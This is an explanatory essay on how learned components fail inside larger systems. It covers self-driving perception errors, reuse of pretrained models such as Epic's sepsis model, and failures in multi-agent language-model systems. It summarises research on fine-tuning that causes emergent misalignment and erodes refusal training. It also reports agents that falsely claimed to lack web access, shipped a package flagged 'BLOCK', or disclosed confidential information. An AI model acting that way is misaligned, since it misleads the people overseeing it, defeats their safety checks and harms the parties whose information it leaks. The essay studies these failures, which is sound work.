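First, the classifier's overall accuracy is an average over test data. If a situation makes up a fraction w of the test frames, accuracy on those frames can fall from 100% to zero while the overall score drops by only w. For example, if one frame in 10,000 shows a vehicle being towed at an odd angle, getting all of those frames wrong lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. But when the car encounters such a vehicle on the road, the classifier may give the planner the wrong answer every time.

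The second is that errors cluster. Suppose first that they don't, and that each frame is wrong with probability 0.01 independently of the others. At 10 frames a second, the chance of an unbroken one-second history is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

and the chance for an object in view for 5.6 seconds, as Elaine Herzberg was, is

0.99⁵⁶ ≈ 57%

So a prediction stage that starts again after every wrong label, as Uber's did, would lose the history of nearly half of such objects at least once.

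Real errors tend to persist, because the cause persists: the same odd angle, the same shadow, the same truck in the way. Suppose that errors come in runs averaging 20 frames, or two seconds, and still make up 1% of frames. A run then ends at each frame with probability 1/20, and to keep the overall rate at 1%, a new run must start after a correct frame with probability

(0.01 / 0.99) × (1/20) ≈ 0.0005

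The two systems have the same accuracy but very different behaviour:

| | Independent errors | Errors in runs averaging 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Frames labelled correctly | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that ten frames in a row are all right | 90.4% | 98.6% |
| Chance that ten frames in a row are all wrong | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 160 |

Which system is better depends on the component that uses its output. Uber's prediction stage would have worked better with the second, because it interrupts fewer tracking histories. A planner that waits for ten matching labels before accepting them would be almost immune to the first system's errors, but with the second it would accept a wrong label about once in 160 tries. An engineer who knows only the 99% figure can't tell the two systems apart. A useful guarantee would also limit how long an error can last and state the conditions under which that limit holds.

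The sensor firm could write "between 0 and 50 °C", but nobody has a comparable list of the scenes in which a given network recognises people. Engineers can name some conditions, such as darkness, rain or partly hidden objects, and measure each one separately, but they can't be sure that the list is complete. Waymo presumably had not listed a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

The third reason is that perception and planning depend on each other. The planner needs accurate perception to drive safely, but its choices change what the sensors can see next, which affects how accurate perception is. Cruise's car drove so close to the woman that its own body hid her from the lidar. When engineers change the planner, the car stops in different places and its sensors get different views, so an accuracy measured with the old planner no longer strictly applies. In the tank, taking time into account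 resolved this circular dependence because each guarantee held exactly at every step, but a guarantee that holds 99% of the time doesn't carry forward in the same way.

### Component scores and driving results

A component score compares a stage's output with the right answers on recorded drives. It treats most errors alike, whether or not they matter for driving. Imagine a scene with 50 objects, of which two are in space that the car will need in the next few seconds. Detector A misses 1% of objects at random. Detector B misses 2%, but never one of the two that matter. A has the better score, and in about 2% of scenes

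1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

it misses something the car could hit. B never does.

Planner-centred scores are meant to correct this. Engineers run the planner twice on the same recorded scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two plans differ. B scores better than A on this measure. But the score depends on the planner, so changing the planner can change how the detectors rank.

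It also misses the loop, because a recorded scene doesn't react. Suppose that a driving system makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, over T steps. If it always recovers immediately, the expected number of bad steps is εT. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into a situation unlike anything in its training data and it never recovers, so a mistake at step t spoils all the remaining steps. The expected number is then about

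εT²/2

With ε = 0.001 and ten seconds of driving at 10 steps a second, the first formula gives 0.1 bad steps and the second gives about 5. Both systems have the same score on recorded drives, so telling them apart requires a closed-loop test.

In Waymo's school-bus release, one stage changed and the driving got worse. Waymo does not report how the new prediction method scored by itself, but it is unlikely to have released one that did worse than the old one. Simulating the new predictions together with the old feature, near a bus that stayed stopped, could have revealed the conflict. The simulation would have had to continue after the car first stopped, because a test that ended there would have passed.

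Closed-loop simulation also has limits. Cruise used simulations and its driving history to find out when its pull-over fault might recur, which took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. Simulated sensors show a pedestrian under a car only as well as engineers have modelled the view beneath the bumper. Road evidence is more convincing but requires many encounters. If a car handles n school bus encounters without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, so showing that cars fail fewer than once in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 without a failure. A fleet of 3,067 cars could collect those within days on school routes, but any remaining faults would appear in front of children.

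### One network instead of stages

Some developers replace the separate stages with a single network, trained end to end, which turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. (End-to-end training is unrelated to end-to-end testing.) Such a system passes no labels between stages that could flicker, and has no damage score that reduces an object to one number. Training also adjusts every part of the network according to how well the whole car drives, which isn't possible when perception is scored separately.

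The recalls give this approach some support, because in several cases the car had the information but did not get it to where it was needed. A camera on the Cruise car showed the woman's legs throughout the dragging. According to Fox Business, the software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but the system did not use that fact. A single network could in principle have learned to use both clues.

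A neural network would have needed training examples, however. Comparable events were so rare that Cruise took three weeks to search for them, and a network trained mostly on ordinary driving gets few examples of a person under the car. An engineer can write the rule "after hitting something you can't identify, stay still" without any examples.

The main argument against using a single network is that its faults are harder to find and fix. Waymo traced the pole collision to a low damage score in the software and a missing road edge in the map, and it corrected both within about two weeks. If a single network had steered into the pole, engineers would have known only that it did. They could have added poles to the training data, but retraining can change how the car behaves in any other situation. The school-bus release changed one method and disrupted a feature that depended on it. In a single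 network, almost every part depends on the others, and engineers have no list of dependent features to recheck after a change.

But explicit stages don't guarantee a clear diagnosis. Waymo's reports on the gates and the construction zones don't make clear whether the car failed to recognise something or responded badly, though reports written for a regulator may be vaguer than the engineers' own. An interface is useful only if somebody states what each side needs and tests it after every change, and having stages didn't lead anyone to check the new predictions against the old feature in time.

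Replacing separate stages with a single network removes the interfaces between them, but the network still relies on its cameras, training data, brakes and remote staff. Uber's conflict with Volvo's braking system, for example, would have been the same with one network as with three stages. The assumption that today's roads resemble the training data becomes more important, and it is also the hardest to write down.

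In intermediate designs, developers can train the stages together but have the network also output the objects it detects and the paths it predicts, so that people can check them. These outputs are reliable evidence about the car's decisions only if the planner uses nothing else. If it also receives internal signals that nobody can read, the network may detect a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if the road were clear.

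Another option is a separate, simple monitor that stops the car whenever something occupies the road within its braking distance. Cruise's car had something similar, and it braked because it detected occupied space ahead. Koopman counts that among the things that went right, although the braking came too late to prevent the impact. The monitor's specification is short enough to test, and it doesn't depend on how the object is labeled. Its weakness is false alarms, which were also why Uber suppressed braking. Waymo presumably uses its damage score so that a car need not stop for a plastic bag. A monitor without such a score would have stopped for the pole, but also for every bag.

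## What can go wrong when a pretrained model is reused in a new system?

Many developers start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained on a large body of data, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on examples of their own task. A foundation model is a large pretrained model intended for many such uses. The biggest public collection is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*) counted 2.9 million models there, about 100,000 of them added in 2022 and 1.1 million in 2025.

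Reusing such a model resembles reusing Ariane 4's inertial unit on Ariane 5:

| Question | Ariane's inertial unit | A pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| What did the makers check? | The hardware, under harsh conditions | Average scores on test data |
| Where had it worked? | On Ariane 4's flights | On data like the makers' own |
| Which limits did they declare? | None for horizontal velocity | Often none |
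| What changed afterwards? | The trajectory and the countdown | The users and their data, and often the model itself |

Ariane's partners left the software unchanged, but developers who reuse a model often train it further, compress it or convert it to run in different software. Evidence about the original model may therefore not apply to their copy.

### A limit that isn't in the code

A pretrained neural network's limits are harder to find than the limit in Ariane's software. One line of Ariane's program had to fit a number into 16 bits, and an engineer who read that line could work out which rockets were too fast for it. A neural network's code is a list of multiplications and additions that stays the same whatever the network has learned, so reading it doesn't reveal such a limit.

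A network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels receives

224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers

and accepts any values in the usual range from 0 to 255. A street in fog, a child's drawing and random noise are all valid inputs. The network returns a label for each of them and raises no error, whereas Ariane's software at least detected its overflow.

A model's operating envelope depends on its training data, but even with all the training images, engineers cannot deduce which new images the network will recognise. They have to test it on some. In one respect, models are easier to reuse than rocket parts, because they are easier to test. Testing Ariane's inertial unit on the new trajectory required special equipment, but a developer with a few thousand examples from the new setting can run a model on them in hours. Getting examples with known answers is harder.

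### Different patients: Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same formula.

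Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version, so at one extreme it did slightly worse than chance. One suspected reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had noticed the problem.

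Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had done this extra training:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
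| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the first hour had no blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems, where the old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version scored above that range at two of the four systems and below it at one. The model did best where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department. At Michigan and Oregon, more patients developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict.

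A score of 30 would therefore trigger an alert at Michigan and not at Emory if both aimed to catch 60% of cases. An alert can also mean different things when the model is equally accurate everywhere. Let s be the share of sepsis cases it catches, c the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and p the share of patients who develop sepsis. The chance that a flagged patient has sepsis is

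s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.94, as at Emory, 41% of alerts would be correct at Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4%, and 15% at MetroHealth's rate of 1.8%. A nurse who moved between two such hospitals would have to relearn how much to trust the alert.

Epic did declare one limit. The second version's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers discarded those scores and excluded the patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the model caught about

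0.6 × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 42%

of all cases there, although an early warning is worth less for someone who is already septic on arrival. Epic's engineers found this limit by testing, which shows that the maker of a learned model can declare a useful restriction without being able to read it from the code.

The accuracy figures may be somewhat high, because alerts could have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues considered this and found no change in how often the four systems recorded sepsis.

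### Further training that changes more than the task

Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well on the new examples. Developers normally measure performance on the new task, but the adjustment can affect everything else the model does. Makers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, for instance, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes two ways later training can undo that training. The model may refuse less often, or it may develop emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on subjects the examples did not cover.

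Researchers disagree about how common the second effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work from 2025 that found it across model families, sizes and training methods. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 openly available models and found it consistently in only two, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (correlation 0.67). With so few models tested, the true share of models with the consistent effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, assuming the 12 were a random sample.

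Some of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the rate shifts substantially when different judges or cut-offs score the same answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also examined the claim that a little good data quickly repairs an affected model, and found that most of the apparent repair disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A developer who retrains a model this way and sees better scores may therefore not have repaired much.

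In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models learned the new task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers and doesn't offer copies saved during training, lowering the learning rate is an alternative. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

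In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the new examples equally well and stayed better aligned. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the previous result if the last few per cent of fit cause most of the damage. A developer who has to beat a competitor's score on the task would then be under pressure to train into that range.

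Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after training by looking at its internal activity on those questions before training. So the damage depends on the original model as well as the new data, and a developer who switches to a different base model can't assume that the same training recipe is still safe.

A developer can catch either effect by running the same safety tests before and after training, since testing only the finished model would also count faults that the original already had. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does this for eight kinds of bad behaviour. It also compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, which separates the effect of the bad examples from the effect of further training in general.

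### Compression and conversion

Compressing a model usually means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Suppose the numbers lie between −1 and 1 and each is stored in 4 bits, which allows 16 evenly spaced values. Neighbouring values are 2/15, or about 0.13, apart, so rounding changes a number by up to 0.07 and, unlike Ariane's overflow, never raises an error.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) mentions compression as a way to make models faster without losing accuracy. But rounding, one form of compression, shifts all of a network's output scores a little, so the answer changes mostly where the top two scores were close. Average accuracy can hide these changes, just as it can hide failures in rare traffic scenes. In a driving system, the cases with close scores might be the ones with half-hidden pedestrians.

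Two copies of a model can also be equally accurate but give different answers. If each gets 90% of questions right and they fail on different questions, they can disagree on as many as 20%.

Conversion between software frameworks can cause another kind of fault, because the model needs its input in the exact form used in training. In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) identified 915 separate difficulties in 840 problem reports from 31 open-source projects that use pretrained models. Of these, 93 involved handling the model's input and output, most commonly data of the wrong type or shape, which typically stops the program. Other reports concerned wrongly padded images and text split into different units from those the model needed. These faults can make the answers worse without stopping the program.

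Incompatible versions of libraries, operating systems and models accounted for another 42 difficulties, and the format or integrity of model files for 12. Missing or distorted output was the largest group, at 106. These counts probably understate silent faults, since developers report only the problems they notice. Problems with models took an average of 40 days to resolve, against 26 for other problems in the same projects, but the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and one report that stayed open for 1,260 days raises the 40-day average.

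### A new version behind the same name

A developer who downloads a model can keep using the same version by specifying its commit hash, a code that identifies one state of the files. If the model runs on a supplier's servers instead, the developer gets whichever model the supplier is using that day, unless the supplier offers fixed versions. The supplier may replace it with one that scores higher and assume users won't object.

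Replacing a model with a more accurate version can make the whole system less accurate. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 typical questions correctly, and a developer writes rules to correct the ten failures, so that the system answers all 100. The supplier then releases a version that gets 91 right, but its nine mistakes are on other questions. The old rules don't cover them, so the system drops from 100 to 91 even though the model has improved. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in the same way, when a new prediction method disrupted a feature that had worked with the old one.

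When the second version began to trigger the alerts, the four health systems in the sepsis study kept the first version calculating scores in the background, so researchers could compare the two on the same patients. A developer can do the same if the supplier keeps the old version available for a while. Otherwise, the developer can only rerun a stored set of test cases regularly, which will detect a change but not undo it.

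### What engineers can find out

Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers who use Hugging Face. Ten said that important details about models were missing, such as their training data or robustness, and nine said that a model's real performance often differed from its publisher's claims. Some got different results even when they followed the publisher's instructions and used the same hardware. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) found similar problems in the site's forums, where understanding what a model does and interpreting its output were among the most common difficulties.

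A publisher can describe a model in a model card, a document with sections on its purpose, training and limits. Hugging Face didn't require one when the interviews took place. Several studies have counted what the cards contain:

| Study | What it covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) | Models on Hugging Face | Over 60% have no card |
| *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) | 500 models, read by hand | 96% give no risks or limitations; 99% name no unsuitable uses |
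| *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) | 100 cards | Over 90% describe the architecture; limitations seldom appear in depth |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, read by software | 16.7% document technical limitations; 9.8% assess safety risks |
| *Learning From the Best* (2026) | 18 popular cards | 12 mention intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |

The studies used different samples and methods, so their figures don't match exactly, but popular models are clearly better documented than the rest. Erfan and colleagues' figures are probably too low, because their software evidently misses text that a person would find. It found no "intended use" entry for any of the 97,940 models, yet the card for Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator, has a section on intended use.

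A model card may also contain little information. Nearly every model in Erfan and colleagues' data had a description, but the software detected more than placeholder text in only 211 of the descriptions. *Model Hubs and Beyond* compared documentation with performance and found that a good card did not indicate a good model.

Some publishers refer readers to a research paper for a model's results, but Jiang and colleagues point out that readers have no guarantee that the paper tested the same model. This matters for compressed copies, which other people often publish. If a copy's page lists the original's scores, those scores describe a different component.

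Besides consulting documents, the engineers typically downloaded a few candidate models, trained each on their own data, tested them and compared the results. Ariane's partners did not run a trial like this in the new setting.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Ariane's inquiry board wanted suppliers to declare the restrictions that follow from how they built a device. Article 53 of the EU AI Act creates a related duty for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. Providers must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information for those companies to meet their legal duties and have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

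ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII* sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policies, the release date, how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the versions of relevant software. The last two would help with conversion faults, and the release date helps a developer notice a new version.

| | Ariane's inquiry board | EU AI Act, Article 53 |
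|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The supplier of any mission-critical device | The provider of a general-purpose model |
| What | Every restriction on use | Capabilities and limitations, plus the minimum list |
| Who compares it with the new use | A formal review that includes the company responsible for the whole rocket | The company that builds on the model |
| Exceptions | None stated | Trade secrets, and open-source models under certain conditions |

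An acceptable use policy is weaker than a declared limit because it states what the provider permits. A policy that allows medical uses doesn't show whether the model works on a particular hospital's patients. The requirement to explain limitations is closer to what the Board wanted, but a provider can explain only the limitations that someone's tests have found.

Companies that build on a model also have to tell its provider how they plan to use it. A provider that doesn't know a customer plans to use its model for sepsis won't know to test it on patients. Lions and his colleagues wanted the new rocket's trajectory in the unit's specification and test requirements so that the supplier could test for it. This part of Article 53 covers only what providers tell the companies that build on their models.

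Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) describes the open-source exception, which covers models whose licence lets anyone use and modify them. The exception probably exempts many of the publishers whose model cards contain the least information. Models that do only one task also fall outside the requirements, as Epic's sepsis model would even if European hospitals used it. There is a case for the open-source exception, since a volunteer who publishes a model for free might stop if the paperwork grew. Anyone can also test an open model directly, though somebody still has to do so.

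### Does wide use make up for missing limits?

The best argument for reuse is that a popular model gets far more scrutiny than one a single company builds for itself. For example, outside researchers tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model and found it weak, Epic replaced it, and researchers then tested the second version on more than 200,000 visits. A model built by one hospital might have kept a similar flaw for years, because nobody else would have had reason to examine it. The engineers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed mostly reasoned this way, and treated a high number of downloads as a sign that others trusted the model.

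A model's download count doesn't show how well it has been tested. When Jiang and colleagues looked, the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card. Scrutiny can also come late and have little effect. Among the outside tests of Epic's sepsis model that Wong and colleagues cite, the earliest appeared in 2021, three years after the model's release. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the model's second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

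Testing by others is good at finding faults that every user shares, such as the antibiotic orders among the sepsis model's inputs. It is much weaker evidence of how well a model will work in one particular place. AUROCs at the four health systems ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so a fifth hospital could tell from those results only that its own figure was probably somewhere around that range. Michigan tested the model on 32,642 of its own visits and knew its figure to within 0.01.

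## Do systems of several language models fail where the models meet?

Developers also join several pretrained models, or several copies of one, into a single system. Each model acts as an agent, meaning it works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. In a typical system, a planner divides up the task, a worker carries out the steps, a verifier checks the worker's report, and a fourth agent decides on the answer. Developers create these roles mainly by giving each model different instructions, and the agents pass results to one another as ordinary text.

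Developers often test each role alone. To test the verifier, they give it good and bad reports and count how often it tells them apart. The developers choose these inputs, as the engineers did in the bench test of the tank's controller. The test doesn't show what the verifier will do with the report that the real worker writes after its browser fails halfway through a task.

### A message that always looks valid

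A language model accepts any text without raising an error, just as an image classifier accepts any picture. Free text also has no fixed units or range, and no reserved way to report a fault. Suppose the worker has to count the refund requests from March and writes "I found no refund requests." It might have read the whole list and found none, opened an empty page after a timeout, or searched the wrong month. The verifier gets the same sentence in all three cases, just as the tank's controller could not distinguish a dead sensor's last reading from a live one.

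Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested this by deliberately damaging messages between agents. They made more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, which included online shopping, programming and office work. They called a failure silent if the system carried on with the damaged message, without any immediate sign of trouble, and then failed the task:

| What happened to the message | Share of the resulting failures that were silent |
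|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
| The content was altered | 26.3% |
| An out-of-date message arrived | 10.0% |
| A request to the worker never arrived | 2.3% |
| The worker's evidence never arrived, or missed its deadline | 0% |

Ordinary software can detect that a message never arrived, but a message with a piece missing still reads like a complete report. In one run, the verifier accepted a report that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the scoring rule also required the evidence, so the run counted as a failure. Some of the other silent failures may also have been correct answers without proper support.

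The harm also depended on what the receiving agent needed. In one arrangement, altered content ruined 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of programming runs, while missing content ruined 53.0% of shopping runs and all programming runs. How accurate or complete a message has to be therefore depends on how the next agent will use it.

### How often do failures start between agents?

Zhou and colleagues caused the faults themselves, so their figures don't show how often such faults arise in normal use. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures that arose on their own in 1,642 recorded runs of seven popular systems. It sorts them into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. About a third of the failures were in the misalignment group.

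That share probably includes too much. The largest type in the group, at 13.2%, is an agent whose actions don't match its own stated reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Without it, the group shrinks to about

33% − 13% = 20%

The share may also leave out some failures that arise between agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of several projects that have applied these categories to their own cases, describes agents that worked in sequence. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. This counts as poor checking, although the trouble arose where one agent relied on another. A second case did not fit any single category well.

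Cemri and colleagues' annotators agreed closely on how to label the runs, with a kappa of 0.88. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators therefore understood the definitions in the same way, but the definitions may still not separate a faulty interface from a weak model.

Some labelling methods can't make that distinction. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts read records of failed runs and named the one agent most responsible and the step at which it went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the same two labels and keeps them only when all three annotators agree. These labels help a developer decide what to repair first, but because they name only one agent, they can't record a mismatch between two. On Ariane 5, they would have forced a choice between the inertial unit and the main computer that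 misread the unit's failure report.

Labelling only failed runs has another weakness, since the same errors may be common in runs that succeed. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, addressed this by comparing 3,211 debates between agents that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. A language model did most of the labelling, and its broad categories matched those of human annotators well. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates:

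| Kind of error | Successful debates that contained it | Failed debates that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Recovery from an earlier error | 37% | 94% |

Individual mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups, which suggests that the outcome depended on whether the other agents corrected them. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a debate that contains an error and ends in a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. The row on agreement has the same problem. Coordination errors, whose definition is less tied to the outcome, were nearly four times as common in the failed debates.

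Letting the debating agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

### Do more agents multiply errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, and kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same. Their best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for a team with a coordinator. The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

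To count wrong answers, let P be the share of tasks that an arrangement completes. Its error rate relative to a single agent is then

(1 − P of the team) / (1 − P of the single agent)

The fourth column applies this formula to the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report:

| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Success rate | Relative error rate | Published amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
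| Single agent | Not applicable | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | Work separately; a program joins their outputs | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues report relative error rates of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these results, perhaps because they averaged differently. By either calculation, the teams made at most about 30% more errors than a single agent. The published amplification also did not significantly predict team performance.

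In the worst arrangement, agents never exchanged messages, so its errors can't come from misunderstood messages. Nobody compared the agents' outputs, and each agent's mistakes went straight into the result. In the centralised team, messages seem to have prevented more errors than they caused. Omissions of earlier information fell to 8.3%, from 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent, while misunderstandings and similar coordination failures occurred at a rate of 1.8%. Coordination failures rose to 12.4% in the hybrid team, which had the most complicated message traffic.

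Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. A centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial research, where agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, but a team split those steps among separate agents and used much of its budget on messages.

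That budget averaged 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, only a few pages of text. Teams with larger budgets might have lost less.

### The model or the arrangement?

Engineers can tell whether a weak model or a bad interface caused a failure by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Zhou and colleagues did this for 1,408 damaged runs. Changing the model corrected 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures. Changing the arrangement so that the worker's evidence also went directly to the deciding agent corrected 19.3% to 27.0%.

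This favours the arrangement, but the comparison is uneven because the extra route gave the deciding agent an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence, which no change of model could do. The extra route made almost no difference when the evidence was damaged before the worker handed it over. Even when the damage happened at the handover, every programming run with missing content still failed. All three models were also fairly small or cheap: DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen, with 27 and 9 billion parameters. A much stronger model might have noticed more of the gaps, but it couldn't have recovered the missing evidence.

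Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* that changing the lead agent altered scores substantially, whereas changing the specialists it worked with produced about as many gains as losses. This doesn't show that the lead agent alone determines the result, because the scores measured the final document, which the lead agent wrote, and longer documents tended to score higher. A lead agent could therefore ignore the specialists without losing points.

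### Do stronger models make these failures rarer?

Shekkizhar and colleagues used models current in 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. In more than 2,500 runs, each agent acted for a different person or organisation and held documents that the others could not see. Some agents shared goals, while others, such as buyers and sellers, had opposing ones.

They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. If agents had been able to do this in every run, the true rate would probably be below about 3 in 2,500. But they may not have had the chance in some runs, and the automatic labelling may have missed some checks.

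Several of the failures involved the same kinds of assumption as the engineering accidents:

- An agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could still fetch pages with a script. The other agents accepted this and did not try again.
- A lead agent in an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided". Another agent had the report, but the lead had never contacted it.
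- An agent responsible for security wrote "BLOCK" about a malicious software package, and the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. The word had no power to stop anything.

Good results can hide such failures. In a dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks. But one had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault and scored 4 out of 10 for conduct.

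These failures therefore still occur with strong models, but nobody knows whether they have become rarer. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only to show which failures occur, not how often. Cemri and colleagues studied models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 and defined failures differently, so the two sets of results can't show a trend. To find out, someone would need to run several generations of models on the same tasks in the same arrangement.

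Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every arrangement, which suggests they made fewer errors overall. Their most robust finding was that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent can complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Stronger models may therefore reduce these failures partly by making some teams of agents unnecessary.

But using a stronger model doesn't correct a false assumption about its surroundings. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that test environments they had believed were closed were connected to real systems.

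### Checks that don't depend on the agents

In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, claims were checked when the surrounding software checked them. In one case, the software compared two results automatically and returned "FAIL" with the size of the difference. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed form that software can check for completeness. It quotes GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable plain-language handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

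In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, messages with missing content caused 69.6% of the 1,722 silent failures, or about 1,200. As a rough estimate, software that rejected any message without its required parts could have exposed most of these. It would not have caught altered content that still fit the required format, and exposing a failure doesn't repair it. The researchers' recovery method worked only when the missing evidence was still available by another route.

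In the refund example, a form could require the worker to state which month it searched and whether the page loaded. The three meanings of "I found no refund requests" would then become three different messages, if the worker filled in the form correctly. It would be safer for the browser's software to record the month and the page's status, because the verifier would not have to rely on the worker's account of its search.
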